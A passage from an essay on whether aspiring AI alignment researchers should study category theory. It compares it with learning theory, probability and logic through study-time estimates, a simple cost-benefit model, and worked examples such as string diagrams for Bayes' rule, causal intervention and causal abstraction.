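The example matters for alignment because Judea Pearl's standard theory of causal inference starts from a given list of variables, but an AI learning about the world has to choose its own. Garrabrant makes the choice of variables part of the mathematics. According to Hirsh, this is enough to recover much of Pearl's theory and prove some causal relationships from statistical data.

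Category theory could well lead someone to this definition, because a category theorist would naturally think of reversing the arrows. But people could also reach it without category theory, since anyone can notice that six is both 2 + 4 and 2 × 3. Wentworth's definition of a natural latent came out of probability. To establish that category theory is unusually good training, its advocates would need to show that it leads to good definitions more often than other subjects do.

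Algebra and typed programming are the obvious alternatives to category theory. Algebra students learn to look for maps that preserve structure, such as the logarithm, which turns multiplication into addition because log(xy) = log x + log y. Programmers in a typed language such as Haskell have to declare what each function accepts and returns, and the compiler rejects functions that don't fit together. Soares had some of this experience before he read Pierce's book, so we can't tell from his review how much he gained from category theory. He also has a taste for clean abstractions, and people with that taste are more likely to study category theory and might have been good at finding definitions without it.

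The evidence for a special training benefit is therefore mostly testimony. Category theory does go further than a first course in algebra or Haskell in making universal properties and naturality explicit and giving students practice in checking them. Someone who already knows a lot of algebra or Haskell has less to gain from this, but would also learn category theory faster.

### A shared language

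Helm originally included category theory because it lets people carry results between fields. Spivak and Fong (2019) make the same case in their MIT undergraduate course, *Applied Category Theory*, where they describe category theory as a framework for organising formal systems and translating between them. Such a framework could help agent foundations researchers, who draw on decision theory, learning theory, causality and logic, each with its own notation. If researchers in two of these fields are unknowingly studying the same structure, a theorem about it in one field also holds in the other.

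Two abstracts from ACT 2026 give some idea of what this can achieve. Matt Wilson matches the policies of certain AI agents, which act without seeing the full state of their environment, with objects that physicists use to study causal order. Some of these objects describe events with no definite causal order. Wilson applies those to problems with several agents and finds one where the corresponding policies earn more reward than any policy with a fixed order. This brings ideas from physics into the theory of agents, but it isn't clear how a developer could use it, since agents on ordinary computers act in a definite order.

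Robin Lorenz and Sean Tull's work is closer to current AI safety. Researchers who study the inside of a neural network sometimes say that it implements a simpler causal model, but there are several competing definitions of this. Lorenz and Tull show that several of these definitions are natural transformations between a detailed model and a simpler one, much like Wentworth's pot of water. They also derive a new, stricter definition, which requires the individual components of the two models to correspond. A newcomer who knows what a natural transformation is can learn the general definition and treat the others as special cases. But they still need to understand causal models first, or, like Saarelma, they'll have a unification of things they can't use.

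The usefulness of a shared language also depends on how many people speak it. Daniel Romero Schellhorn, in another abstract from the same conference, calls the divide between the AI and category theory communities "deep". The divide may be narrowing, as ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a tutorial on category theory for trustworthy AI models in 2026. Iliad's *Announcing*, the notice for that year's Agent Foundations conference, lists decision theory, learning theory, abstractions, causality, logical induction and bounded optimality as topics and doesn't mention category theory. Yet the growing use of applied category theory that Jonty Male described to Moby-Dick extends to work on natural latents and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and act when no single probability distribution can be trusted.

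Most of the topics on Iliad's list already share probability as a common language. Someone who knows both probability and category theory can translate a categorical result for colleagues who know only probability, but a newcomer who learns category theory first will have very few colleagues to discuss their work with.

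## What the hours cost and what other mathematics gives in return

Few colleagues know category theory, which matters mainly because the subject takes more than a weekend to learn. Estimates for a first course run from about 20 hours to nearly 300, depending partly on whether the student does the exercises.

### How long a first course takes

In 2025 a student preparing for alignment research posted a self-study plan that included a textbook on categorical logic. A commenter who disclaimed any expertise in self-study replied that full-time mathematics undergraduates typically get through the equivalent of a few slim textbooks every few months, so someone studying alone alongside other work should consider a couple a year an achievement and choose them carefully. The commenter gave category theory as an example of a subject that might not merit a textbook, and would hold off on any subject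 that wasn't clearly relevant and also took a lot of exercises to understand. Category theory seems to meet the second condition, since Soares got most of his benefit from exercises. For statistics, Bayesian probability and perhaps logic, the commenter thought most of the value was in the concepts, which a reader can often get by skimming.

Soares himself went much faster. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity* he describes reading seven textbooks in 18 weeks of 2013, finishing five, in just under 500 hours. If the two unfinished books count as half each, that is about 80 hours a book. He usually studied 30 to 40 hours a week on top of a full-time job, which was stressful enough that he twice caught himself grinding his teeth in his sleep. At 80 hours a book, reading a couple of textbooks a year takes about three hours a week. The two accounts therefore differ less on how hard mathematics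 is than on how much of a week a person can give to it.

One of the seven was Pierce's short book on category theory, and Soares had been dabbling in the subject since 2008, so a beginner with a longer textbook could need more than 80 hours. The reading order he suggested for people with a background like his included set theory, computability and logic, and the start of model theory, but not category theory.

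Wentworth told a reader that most of the material in his study guide had taken him five to six years to learn, starting in high school. The guide has about 25 headings, an average of ten or twelve weeks each, though he studied many of them at the same time and some took far longer than others. He needed three textbooks and four courses, including two on linear systems, to learn linear algebra well. He doubted that anyone could save more than a year or two without better study materials, but he found it plausible that some people could go twice as fast outside college.

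University workloads allow a more direct comparison. At the University of Edinburgh, *Category Theory* (2025), a course for advanced undergraduates, and *Machine Learning Theory* (2024) carried the same credit and a nominal 100 hours of work. The first included 22 hours of lectures and 69 of independent study, and the second 18 and 73. (Edinburgh closed *Machine Learning Theory* in July 2025 and suggested a replacement.) Other universities allow more time for category theory. The University of Bergen's master's course takes 270 hours, and the University of Gothenburg's *Category Theory* (2026) carries 7.5 credits, or about five weeks of full-time work in Sweden.

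The low estimates mostly count teaching time. Tobias Fritz taught an introductory course of about 20 hours from the first four chapters of Emily Riehl's *Category Theory in Context* (2016). According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Spivak and Fong's course had a one-hour lecture every weekday for three weeks, plus optional half-hour discussions. That is about as much teaching as at Edinburgh, without the 69 hours of private study. So 20 hours is a fair estimate for learning to recognize the main ideas, and 100 to 270 hours for learning to use some of them.

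Prerequisites can add to the study time. Edinburgh requires its category theory students to have passed an honours course in algebra, and says that those who have also taken group theory or topology will have an advantage. Its learning theory students needed a good understanding of probability and standard machine learning methods, which most people entering alignment want anyway. Steve Awodey wrote his textbook *Category Theory* (2006) for readers without the algebra, because most of his own students didn't know what a free group was and so learned nothing from hearing that it is an example of an adjoint. He still thought it wrong to leave out examples and applications altogether.

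A newcomer with a job who can study ten hours a week has about 260 hours in six months. That would cover both Edinburgh courses with some time to spare, or almost all of Bergen's. AI tools may reduce the hours these courses take, though they would do the same for the alternative subjects.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose p is the chance that a newcomer will use category theory in their research, V is its value if they do, and A is the value of the best other use of the same hours. The net value of learning category theory is then pV − A.

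The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a newcomer has 100 hours to spend, and value is measured in hours of research time saved. They have a 20% chance of using category theory, which would save them 500 hours, so pV is 100. The best alternative is learning theory, which they have a 60% chance of using and which would save them 300 hours, so A is 180. The net value of category theory is therefore −80. Choosing it would be a mistake, even though it would on average save as many hours as it took to learn.

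The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at their central values.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Net value at low | Net value at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of use (p) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 | −155 | +270 |
| Value when used (V) | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | −130 | +20 |
| Value of the alternative (A) | 60 | 180 | 240 | +40 | −140 |

Doubling p has the same effect as doubling V, because the model multiplies them. The chance of use affects the answer most because it varies so much between people. It might be 5% for someone who plans to work on learning theory and 90% for someone about to join a Safeguarded AI team that uses category theory every day. With the other inputs at their central values, category theory is the better choice only if the chance of use is above 36%. The value of the alternative could be as low as 60 for someone who already knows probability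 and learning theory well, which would make category theory the better choice even at a 20% chance of use.

Of the three, p is the easiest to investigate. The 2013 Chalmers University course *Category Theory and Functional Programming* set aside 12 hours for each chapter of its book but only four for a literature search, in which students looked for papers connecting category theory to their own research. A newcomer could do such a search first and, if it turns up nothing, leave category theory until a paper requires it.

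Anyone who thinks V is far too low because alignment theory mainly lacks good definitions has to raise A as well, since the definition of natural latents came from probability. Their argument for raising V is that if one good definition would save the field 5,000 hours, even a 5% chance of finding it is worth 250 hours, which is more than 180.

Under the model, learning a little category theory can also be better than learning a lot. Suppose 20 hours of it gives the newcomer a 20% chance of saving 250 hours, by letting them follow papers they would otherwise have had to skip. The expected saving is 50 hours. Taking those 20 hours from the learning theory course would lose a fifth of the course's value, which is 36 hours, or probably less, because the last hours of a course tend to teach less than the first.

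The model wrongly treats p as fixed. People who have spent 100 hours on category theory will look for places to use it and may choose their research accordingly. That makes them more likely to use it but doesn't make using it any more valuable.

### Learning theory: how many examples are enough

The size of A depends on what other courses teach. One of the first general results in learning theory concerns how well good performance in training predicts performance on new cases.

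Suppose a developer wants a filter that labels requests to an AI system as dangerous or harmless. The filter has 20 yes-or-no settings, so there are 2^20 possible filters, or about a million. The developer finds one that labels every training example correctly. It may have done so by luck, so the developer wants to be 99% sure that it will mislabel at most 5% of new requests.

Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, lecture notes from a Princeton course, give a sufficient number of examples m:

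m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of possible filters, δ is the acceptable chance of ending up with a bad one, and ε is the acceptable error rate. With |H| = 2^20, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the numerator is 13.86 + 4.61 = 18.47. Dividing by 0.05 gives 369.4, so 370 examples are enough.

The proof is short. A filter that mislabels more than 5% of requests has less than a 95% chance of getting any one example right. Its chance of getting all m right is less than 0.95^m, which is at most e^(−0.05m). There are at most |H| such filters, so the chance that at least one of them gets all m right is at most |H| times e^(−0.05m). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

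A student can change the numbers to see how each affects the number of examples required. Squaring the number of filters, from a million to a trillion, raises the requirement only to 647 examples, whereas halving the acceptable error rate doubles the requirement. In base 2, the logarithm of |H| is the number of bits needed to name a filter, so each extra bit adds the same number of examples if nothing else changes.

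Robert Schapire, who taught the course, showed the class how too few examples can mislead. He asked the students to guess how he had labelled a list of whole numbers with 0s and 1s. The best guesser got eight of the first ten right but only six of the next ten. Schapire had chosen the labels by flipping coins. If 20 people guess at random, there is about a two-thirds chance that at least one will get eight or more out of ten. A developer who tries many versions of a model on one small safety test and keeps the best performer can be fooled in the same way.

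The theorem assumes that new requests come from the same source as the training examples, and alignment researchers are often most worried about cases where they don't. It also greatly overestimates how many examples neural networks need. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) treats each possible setting of a model's parameters as a separate hypothesis, so the number of bits needed to name one hypothesis is the number of parameters times the bits used to store each parameter. An image classifier with 25 million parameters of 32 bits each would then need about 11 billion examples to get the guarantee above, but engineers have trained such classifiers successfully on about a million photographs. Storing the parameters more precisely increases the number of examples required for the guarantee, even if the classifier behaves almost identically.

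Later parts of a first course partly fix this. A rule that labels everything above some threshold as dangerous has infinitely many versions, so the formula gives no answer. Schapire and Cofer show by a separate argument that (1/ε)ln(2/δ) examples are enough, or 106 for the same error and confidence. The Edinburgh course then covered VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, however precisely the computer stores them.

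One participant in the discussion under Wentworth's guide knew of no practically useful result in the whole history of learning theory. Princeton LIPS's *Learning Theory*, a post from a machine learning research group, defends the subject by comparing it to complexity theory, which saves people from searching for fast exact solutions to problems that probably have none. Researchers can likewise use results on what is hard to learn to decide when to change the problem. Learning theory also gives alignment researchers a standard for judging new proposals. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* asks what infra-Bayesianism has achieved that the classical theory had not, and readers need to know the classical guarantees to follow the answer.

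Learning theory courses also teach definitions. One aim of the Edinburgh course was to teach students to state precise requirements for the properties they want from a learning system. It covered differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system publishes. Roughly, adding or removing one record may change the probability of any result by at most some factor k. If a system publishes two such results, the factor for the pair is at most k². This is a precise definition of a safety property, with a simple composition rule, and it came from outside category theory.

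### Probability: when independent checks are not independent

An introductory probability course on MIT OpenCourseWare includes an example with two unfair coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. Someone picks one of them at random, without saying which, and flips it twice.

The chance of heads on either flip is 0.5, because the two biases average out. The chance of two heads is 0.41, because coin A gives two heads with probability 0.81, coin B with probability 0.01, and the coins are equally likely. If the flips were independent, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. After one head, the chance of another is 0.41/0.5, or 82%, so the flips are dependent overall. But they are independent given the coin, so anyone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the second flip from the first.

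In the recorded version of the example, the MIT OpenCourseWare lecturer asks whether ten heads in a row should change our beliefs about the eleventh flip. They should, because coin A is over three billion times as likely as coin B to produce that run, so the chance of another head is almost exactly 90%.

This is easy to get wrong in AI safety. Suppose a company runs ten monitors, each of which misses half of all attacks. If their mistakes were independent, about one attack in a thousand would get past all ten. But suppose the monitors are copies of one model, and each copy misses 90% of one type of attack, which makes up half of all attacks, and 10% of the rest. Each monitor still misses half of all attacks, but about 17% of attacks now get past all ten. The type of attack corresponds to the coin, and adding more copies of the same monitor does little about this shared weakness.

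The example takes perhaps an hour to learn, and much of agent foundations builds on it. Wentworth's natural latents and causal models both rely on the same idea of conditional independence. So do Markov categories, where category theorists have to redefine it in their own terms.

### Logic: what a system can prove about its own proofs

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is probably the result in logic most directly relevant to an AI that trusts its own reasoning. It applies to any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has rules a computer can check. If such a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", then it can also prove P.

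According to the theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising, because one would expect a sensible system to prove it for every P. But a system that did so would prove it for "0 = 1", and would therefore also prove that 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". Kurt Gödel showed how to construct sentences that refer to themselves like this. If the system can prove L, it can also prove that L is provable, because it can check the proof. Together with L, this gives P. So if L is provable, P is provable, and the system can prove this implication itself. Now assume that the system can also prove "if P is provable, then P". It can then prove "if L is provable, then P". This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L, and therefore P.

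Gödel's theorem about consistency is the case where P is "0 = 1". The general version is more informative about the self-modifying AI that MIRI had in mind, whose successor uses the same axioms. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and the AI tries to show beforehand that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can show this for a given action only if it can already prove that the action is safe, which makes the successor's proof unnecessary. The AI could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

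Studying logic can lead to research results. By the end of his 18 weeks, Soares had helped Benja Fallenstein discover one about "tiling agents", MIRI's name for the general topic. He had a computer science degree, and people who spend 500 hours on logic and discover nothing are less likely to write about it, so his outcome was probably unusually good.

The theorem matters much less for an AI that relies on evidence rather than formal proof. A newcomer who expects to work on such systems should assume they are less likely to use it, as with category theory.

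### What category theory gives by comparison

A first course in category theory mostly teaches definitions and ways of organising other mathematics. MathGloss, an online project that matches mathematical terms to Wikidata entries, found 493 marked concepts, some of them duplicates, in Riehl's textbook of about 240 pages. Riehl reports that category theorists often see stating the right definitions as the hard part, and find the theorems fairly easy after that.

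She rejects the complaint that category theory has no theorems, and ends the book with a list of them. Many of her examples of their use come from other branches of mathematics. In her fourth chapter, a single theorem about adjunctions yields five corollaries, in set theory, linear algebra, arithmetic with infinite numbers, group theory and module theory. Readers who know all five subjects may be delighted to find one argument behind all five results, but a newcomer to alignment may know only one or two of the subjects.

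Another of Riehl's corollaries is that choosing second against an opponent is never worse than choosing first. Suppose a developer picks one of two defences and an attacker picks one of two attacks. The developer scores 1 if the defence matches the attack and 0 if it doesn't. A developer who chooses first can guarantee only 0, while one who sees the attack first always scores 1. Riehl derives the corollary from a theorem about changing the order of two kinds of construction, but it also has a direct proof. A defence's worst score is no higher than its score against any particular attack, which is no higher than the best score that any defence gets against that attack. Riehl says the categorical proofs of her corollaries package an argument so that people can reuse it, but she doesn't claim they are necessarily more efficient.

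Her first chapter contains a more impressive example, Brouwer's fixed point theorem for the disc. If someone stirs a disc continuously, keeping every point within the disc, at least one point ends up where it started. If every point moved, we could draw a line from each point's new position through its old position to the edge. Sending each point to the place where its line meets the edge would give a continuous map from the disc to its boundary circle that keeps every point of the circle in place. Going from the circle into the disc and back to the circle would then be the identity.

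The fundamental group is a functor that records the different ways to loop around a space. For the circle it gives the whole numbers, which count how many times a loop winds round. For the disc it gives only 0, because every loop in a disc shrinks to a point. A functor preserves composition and identities, so going from the whole numbers to 0 and back would have to leave every whole number unchanged. But this sends 1 to 0, so no such map exists, and some point must have stayed still.

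Economists and game theorists use Brouwer's theorem, in any number of dimensions, to prove equilibria exist, so a student of agency might well care about it. Category theory makes the last step of the two-dimensional proof very quick, but the student still has to learn from topology that the circle's loops correspond to the integers.

This comparison is unfair to category theory. The other subjects were each judged on a favourite theorem, while category theory was judged on a whole course. Its value also depends more than theirs on what else the student knows. Category theory can connect probability, logic and algebra for someone who has already studied them, so the same 100 hours would be worth more to them later than at the start. A subject can also disappoint at first and still be worth learning. Wentworth considers linear algebra a foundation of the field, but he warns that it will probably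 seem very abstract the first time, without good examples of its uses.

A first course in category theory also gives access to later material, a benefit that counting corollaries leaves out. *Polynomial Functors* (2023), a textbook on a mathematical theory of interacting systems, is for readers who can already define and give examples of basic notions in category theory. Patient readers can learn category theory from the book itself by studying one category in depth, but most people who want to model agents this way would find a first course useful.

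The Edinburgh syllabus also poorly represents what alignment theorists recommend. It lists monoidal categories only as one of several optional topics at the end, so a student could spend all 100 hours without drawing a string diagram. The two books on its reading list are Leinster's and Riehl's, and Fong and Spivak complained in 2018 that even good modern introductions like these left monoidal categories out. Their own textbook introduces wiring diagrams in its second chapter. Each chapter starts fairly easily and gets harder, so a reader who gets stuck can skip to the next one. A newcomer who wants only string diagrams could therefore reach them in much less than 100 hours.

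## String diagrams for probability and causation

String diagrams are the part of category theory closest to the mathematics that alignment theorists already use. They closely resemble Bayesian networks, which are graphs whose arrows run from causes to their effects. In *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing*, Waseem (2024) traces the notation to Roger Penrose, who used it to keep track of indices in physics, and Günter Hotz, who invented it independently for digital circuits. André Joyal and Ross Street worked out the exact connection with categories in the 1990s.

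### Boxes, wires and coins

In a string diagram, each wire stands for an object of a monoidal category and each box for an arrow. Joining the output of one box to the input of another composes the two arrows, and drawing boxes side by side composes them in parallel. Someone working with diagrams never has to apply the associative law or the law that makes parallel and sequential composition compatible, because the two sides of each law are the same picture.

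For probability, the objects are finite sets and the arrows are stochastic matrices, which are tables of non-negative numbers whose columns each sum to 1. Suppose a monitor reads every request to an AI system and raises an alarm for 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless requests. Its matrix has columns (0.9, 0.1) for attacks and (0.05, 0.95) for harmless requests, with the chance of an alarm listed first. A box with no input is a probability distribution, such as (0.01, 0.99) if 1% of requests are attacks. Connecting boxes multiplies their matrices, so the chance of an alarm on a random request is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.85%. Boxes side by side act independently, so their probabilities multiply.

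Probability also needs operations for copying and discarding values, which not every monoidal category has. A Markov category is a monoidal category that has both operations for every object. The operations obey a few laws (for example, copying a value and discarding one of the copies changes nothing), and running a process and then discarding its output must be the same as discarding its input. Stochastic matrices satisfy this last condition because their columns sum to 1.

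Copying needs more care. In the drawings below, processes run from left to right and ● copies a value. The first drawing shows a single flip of a fair coin, with the result copied, and the second shows flips of two coins.

```
           ┌──── first
[coin]─────●
           └──── second

[coin]────────── first

[coin]────────── second
```

With the outcomes ordered heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails, the first drawing gives probabilities (1/2, 0, 0, 1/2), because a copy always matches the original. The second gives (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The drawings therefore represent different distributions, although each wire on its own is a fair coin in both.

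We can use this difference to define a deterministic process as one where copying the output gives the same result as copying the input and running the process separately on each copy. The coin flip isn't deterministic by this definition, and the stochastic matrices that are deterministic are exactly the ordinary functions. The definition doesn't mention probability, so it also works without numbers. For example, if we record only which results are possible, copying the result of one flip gives two possible pairs but flipping twice gives four, so the coin flip still isn't deterministic.

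### Bayes' rule as a picture

Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are attacks, and the monitor raises an alarm on 90 of them. It also raises an alarm on 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests. The probability that a request was an attack, given an alarm, is therefore 90/585, or about 15%.

Category theorists express the same reasoning as an equation between two diagrams.

```
            ┌────────────── request
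[prior]─────●
            └──[monitor]─── alarm or silence

                        equals

                       ┌──[inverse]─── request
[prior]──[monitor]─────●
                       └────────────── alarm or silence
```

The first diagram samples a request from the prior, copies it, keeps one copy, and runs the monitor on the other. The second runs the monitor first, copies its verdict, keeps one copy, and uses the other to guess the request. The Bayesian inverse is any box for this guessing step that makes the two joint distributions equal. For an attack with an alarm, the first diagram gives 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The second gives 0.0585 times the unknown entry of the inverse, so that entry is 0.009/0.0585, or about 0.154. The same method gives about a 0.1% chance of an attack when the monitor stays silent.

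The picture adds nothing to the arithmetic, and most people will find the example of 10,000 requests easier to follow. It does show that the inverse depends on the prior as well as the monitor, because the prior appears on both sides of the equation. If 10% of requests were attacks, two out of three alarms from the same monitor would be correct. The equation also leaves the inverse undetermined for any verdict that never occurs, consistent with the usual rule that you can't condition on an event of probability zero.

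The notation starts to help when steps are chained. Suppose a faulty logging system sometimes records the monitor's verdict wrongly, and an investigator sees only the log. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, prove that the investigator can invert each step separately, going first from log to verdict and then from verdict to request, as long as each inversion uses the right prior. Their proof consists of redrawing the diagram, so it applies to every setting that obeys the same rules.

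One such setting replaces probabilities with sets of possibilities. If the monitor can raise an alarm for both attacks and harmless requests, then after an alarm the request could be either. If it never raises one for harmless requests, the request must be an attack. The same equation defines the inverse in this setting as in the probabilistic one.

### Causal intervention as surgery

Bayes' rule describes what an observer should conclude from seeing an event, which can differ from what would follow if someone made the event happen. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, explain the difference with an example adapted from Judea Pearl. A scientist finds that smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers. A tobacco company replies that some hidden factor, perhaps a gene or a stressful job, might cause both smoking and cancer. The scientist then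 measures tar in people's lungs and assumes that smoking affects cancer only through tar and that the hidden factor doesn't affect tar directly.

```
            ┌──[smoking]──●──[tar]──●──┐
[hidden]────●             │         │ [cancer]─── C
            │             S         T  │
            └──────────────────────────┘
```

The scientist can observe the wires S, T and C. A clinical trial would randomly assign people to smoke or not, so the hidden factor would no longer affect who smokes. In the diagram, this means replacing the smoking box with a random choice and discarding the box's input (marked ×).

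```
            ┌─× [random]──●──[tar]──●──┐
[hidden]────●             │         │ [cancer]─── C
            │             S         T  │
            └──────────────────────────┘
```

Jacobs and colleagues define the cut, which represents an intervention, as a functor from string diagrams to string diagrams. This makes precise the idea that an intervention changes one mechanism and leaves the others unchanged.

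No ethics committee would approve the trial, so the scientist has to predict its result from the observations. In the paper's invented data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. The tar box is easy to recover because nothing hidden feeds into it. It gives tar to 59% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers. To find the effect of tar itself, the scientist starts with people without tar, among whom one in six non-smokers and one in three smokers get cancer. Weighting these rates by the shares of non-smokers (63%) and smokers (37%) in the whole population gives 23%. The same calculation for people with tar gives 76%. The cancer rate in the imagined trial would therefore be 0.41 × 23% + 0.59 × 76%, or about 54%, among those assigned to smoke, and about 25% among those assigned not to. Smoking still causes cancer in this example, but its effect is smaller than the gap between the observed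 rates.

Jacobs and colleagues prove that this works for any diagram of this shape if every combination of values has a nonzero probability. The observed distribution then splits in exactly one way into the tar box and the rest of the diagram, which they call a comb because it has a gap where the box was.

Jacobs and colleagues also give a more general condition for predicting the effect of intervening on one variable. In the class of models that causal theorists usually study, it is equivalent to a condition Jin Tian and Pearl published in 2002, and it applies somewhat more widely. Tian and Pearl's condition is also necessary in those models, so no method can succeed when it fails. Jacobs and colleagues left the diagrammatic proof of necessity for later. At this stage, the diagrammatic work had mostly reproduced known results. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022)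 then used similar surgery to derive a general version of Pearl's do-calculus, his rules for replacing interventions with observations.

### What a Bayesian network already shows

For ordinary probability, Bayesian networks and string diagrams contain the same information, but a reader can see different things in each. Jacobs and colleagues prove that the Bayesian networks on a given graph correspond one to one with the functors that send the graph's string diagrams to stochastic matrices and preserve copying and discarding.

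| | Bayesian network | String diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Node | Wire |
| Mechanism | Arrows into a node, plus a separate table of probabilities | Box |
| Hidden variable | Node with a special label | Wire that never reaches the edge |
| Intervention | Delete the arrows into a node | Replace a box |
| Process still waiting for its input | Needs an extra convention | Wire left open on the input side |

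A network is more compact than a string diagram and is usually better for listing variables and their causes. A string diagram is better for describing a component that somebody will later connect to something else, because it shows exactly what goes in and what comes out.

Diagrams also give a test for independence. The standard rule for Bayesian networks is called d-separation, and its awkward case is a common effect. Suppose an attack and a power cut occur independently, and each can set off an alarm. They become dependent once somebody knows that the alarm went off, because ruling out a power cut then makes an attack more likely. Tobias Fritz and Andreas Klingler proved a diagrammatic version of the rule. One discards the unobserved variables, cuts the wires of the variables being conditioned on, and checks whether the two variables being tested are still connected. If the alarm is unobserved,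 discarding its output removes the alarm box and leaves the attack and the power cut unconnected, whereas if it is observed, the box stays and connects them.

Generality is more of an advantage in some settings than in others. Markov categories cover continuous quantities, although Di Lavore and Román use only a well-behaved class of spaces because conditional probabilities don't always exist outside it. Markov categories also cover sets of possibilities. Quantum systems are harder because physics forbids copying an unknown quantum state, and Jacobs and colleagues offer only some hope of a partial substitute.

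### Does a good controller contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that any good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle, and cognitive scientists often describe brains as Bayesian reasoners with internal models. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) examines whether these are the same kind of model. An alignment theorist might care because the answer bears on when a system that reliably achieves something must have beliefs about the world.

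Suppose a harbour gate should be open at high and low water, when the current is slack, and closed while the tide is running. The tide's four phases are high, falling, low and rising, so once the gate is in step with the tide, it can alternate between open and closed on its own clock. The gate is then a model of the tide in the control theorist's sense, because there is a map from the tide's phases to the gate's states that respects the passage of time. Letting the tide advance and then looking up the gate's state gives the same result as looking up the gate's state and then letting the gate advance, which makes this a commuting square.

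Baltieri and colleagues first prove a version of the principle that makes two main assumptions. The first is that the whole system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point and stays there. The second is that the controller then runs without using its inputs, as the gate does. Under these assumptions, the controller models the whole system, including itself. To conclude that it models only the environment, control theorists also assume that each state of the environment determines the state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues consider this extra assumption strong and hard to motivate. They note that many controllers violate even the assumption about inputs. For example, a thermostat that keeps a draughty room within a few degrees of its target must continue reacting to the draughts.

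Their new theorem shows that any model of this kind also supports a Bayesian interpretation, in which beliefs are sets of possibilities instead of probabilities and always update correctly. In the gate example, each state of the gate represents the set of tide phases that go with it, so "open" means "high or low" and "closed" means "falling or rising". When the gate changes from open to closed, the belief changes from "high or low" to "falling or rising", which is the correct update.

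This is a rather limited kind of belief, because the gate uses no evidence about the tide and its possible beliefs never overlap. A real reasoner might move from "high or low" to "high" after looking out of the window. Baltieri and colleagues acknowledge both limits and conclude that the control theorist's notion of a model is a narrow special case of the Bayesian one.

Category theory contributed mainly the definition. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) had already expressed "this machine's states can be interpreted as Bayesian beliefs" as an equation between string diagrams. They drew a Bayesian network for the machine and its surroundings, but the network could not express their definition, because the map from a machine's state to its beliefs isn't a causal influence and the beliefs may be wrong about the surroundings. Their equation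 used only operations that every Markov category has, so Baltieri and colleagues could reuse it for sets of possibilities. The proof is short, and a patient reader could redo it using only sets.

The sequel, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), drops the assumptions of the internal model principle and proves a simpler, stronger theorem. An agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves and that lies entirely within the desired states. An observer can then treat each agent state as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the model may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple robots that seem to manage without one. The beliefs and goals depend partly on the observer, since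 a different observer could choose a different set. The main definitions need only sets and functions, and the string diagram of the coupled system restates an equation given in the paper. Category theory inspired the idea of interpreting agent states as beliefs, but readers need very little of it to follow the theorem.

### When a simple causal model fits a complicated one

*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives its own definition of when a simple causal model can stand in for a detailed one, such as a neural network. Suppose one unit in a network can be 0, 1 or 2, and the network refuses a request with probability 0.1 when the unit is 0 and 0.8 when it is 1 or 2. A simpler model could treat 1 and 2 as a single value, "on", because setting the unit to either has the same effect. If the probability were 0.9 when the unit is 2, switching the unit "on"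 would have no definite effect, and the simpler model could not stand in for the network.

In their definition, each causal model is a functor, and the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one if there is a natural transformation from the detailed model to the simpler one whose components are all deterministic. The commuting squares express the condition in the example, much as they did for Wentworth's pot of water. Englberger and Dhami prove that, for ordinary Bayesian networks, this definition agrees with one that uses no category theory.

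They also identify the allowed changes to the causal graph, which are merging variables and deleting a variable that isn't a common cause of two others. (Deleting the hidden factor in the smoking example would remove the confounding from the graph.) Any conclusion that follows from Pearl's do-calculus on the simplified graph then holds for the detailed one. Tara Anand and colleagues had proved this for merging, and the new theorem extends it to deletion. This result would let an interpretability researcher reason on a small graph without checking the large one, but the researcher would first have to show that the small graph is an abstraction of the large one, which is usually the hard part.

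Reversing the natural transformation yields a second kind of abstraction, which groups values that respond alike to their causes instead of values that have the same effects. In one example, a campaign can show two advertisements to 100 voters. If some voters respond to the advertisements in the same way, the simpler model needs only the number of yes votes among them. Like Garrabrant's factorisations, this is a fair example of the training benefit that advocates describe.

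The paper's remarks on interpretability are more speculative. Networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons, so researchers can't always change one concept without disturbing others. Englberger and Dhami represent this with a weaker kind of functor. They also describe sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate the concepts, as a search for a suitable natural transformation, but they don't use this description to build or test one.

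Their definition also had a flaw. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, recommend the paper but say that the definition needs "a necessary fix". The repaired definition matches Lorenz and Tull's own stricter one, which compares the models component by component, but many researchers require only that the two models predict the same results for interventions. A newcomer who wants to use this work should therefore also read the later paper and know enough to check a definition.

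### Newcomb's problem with string diagrams

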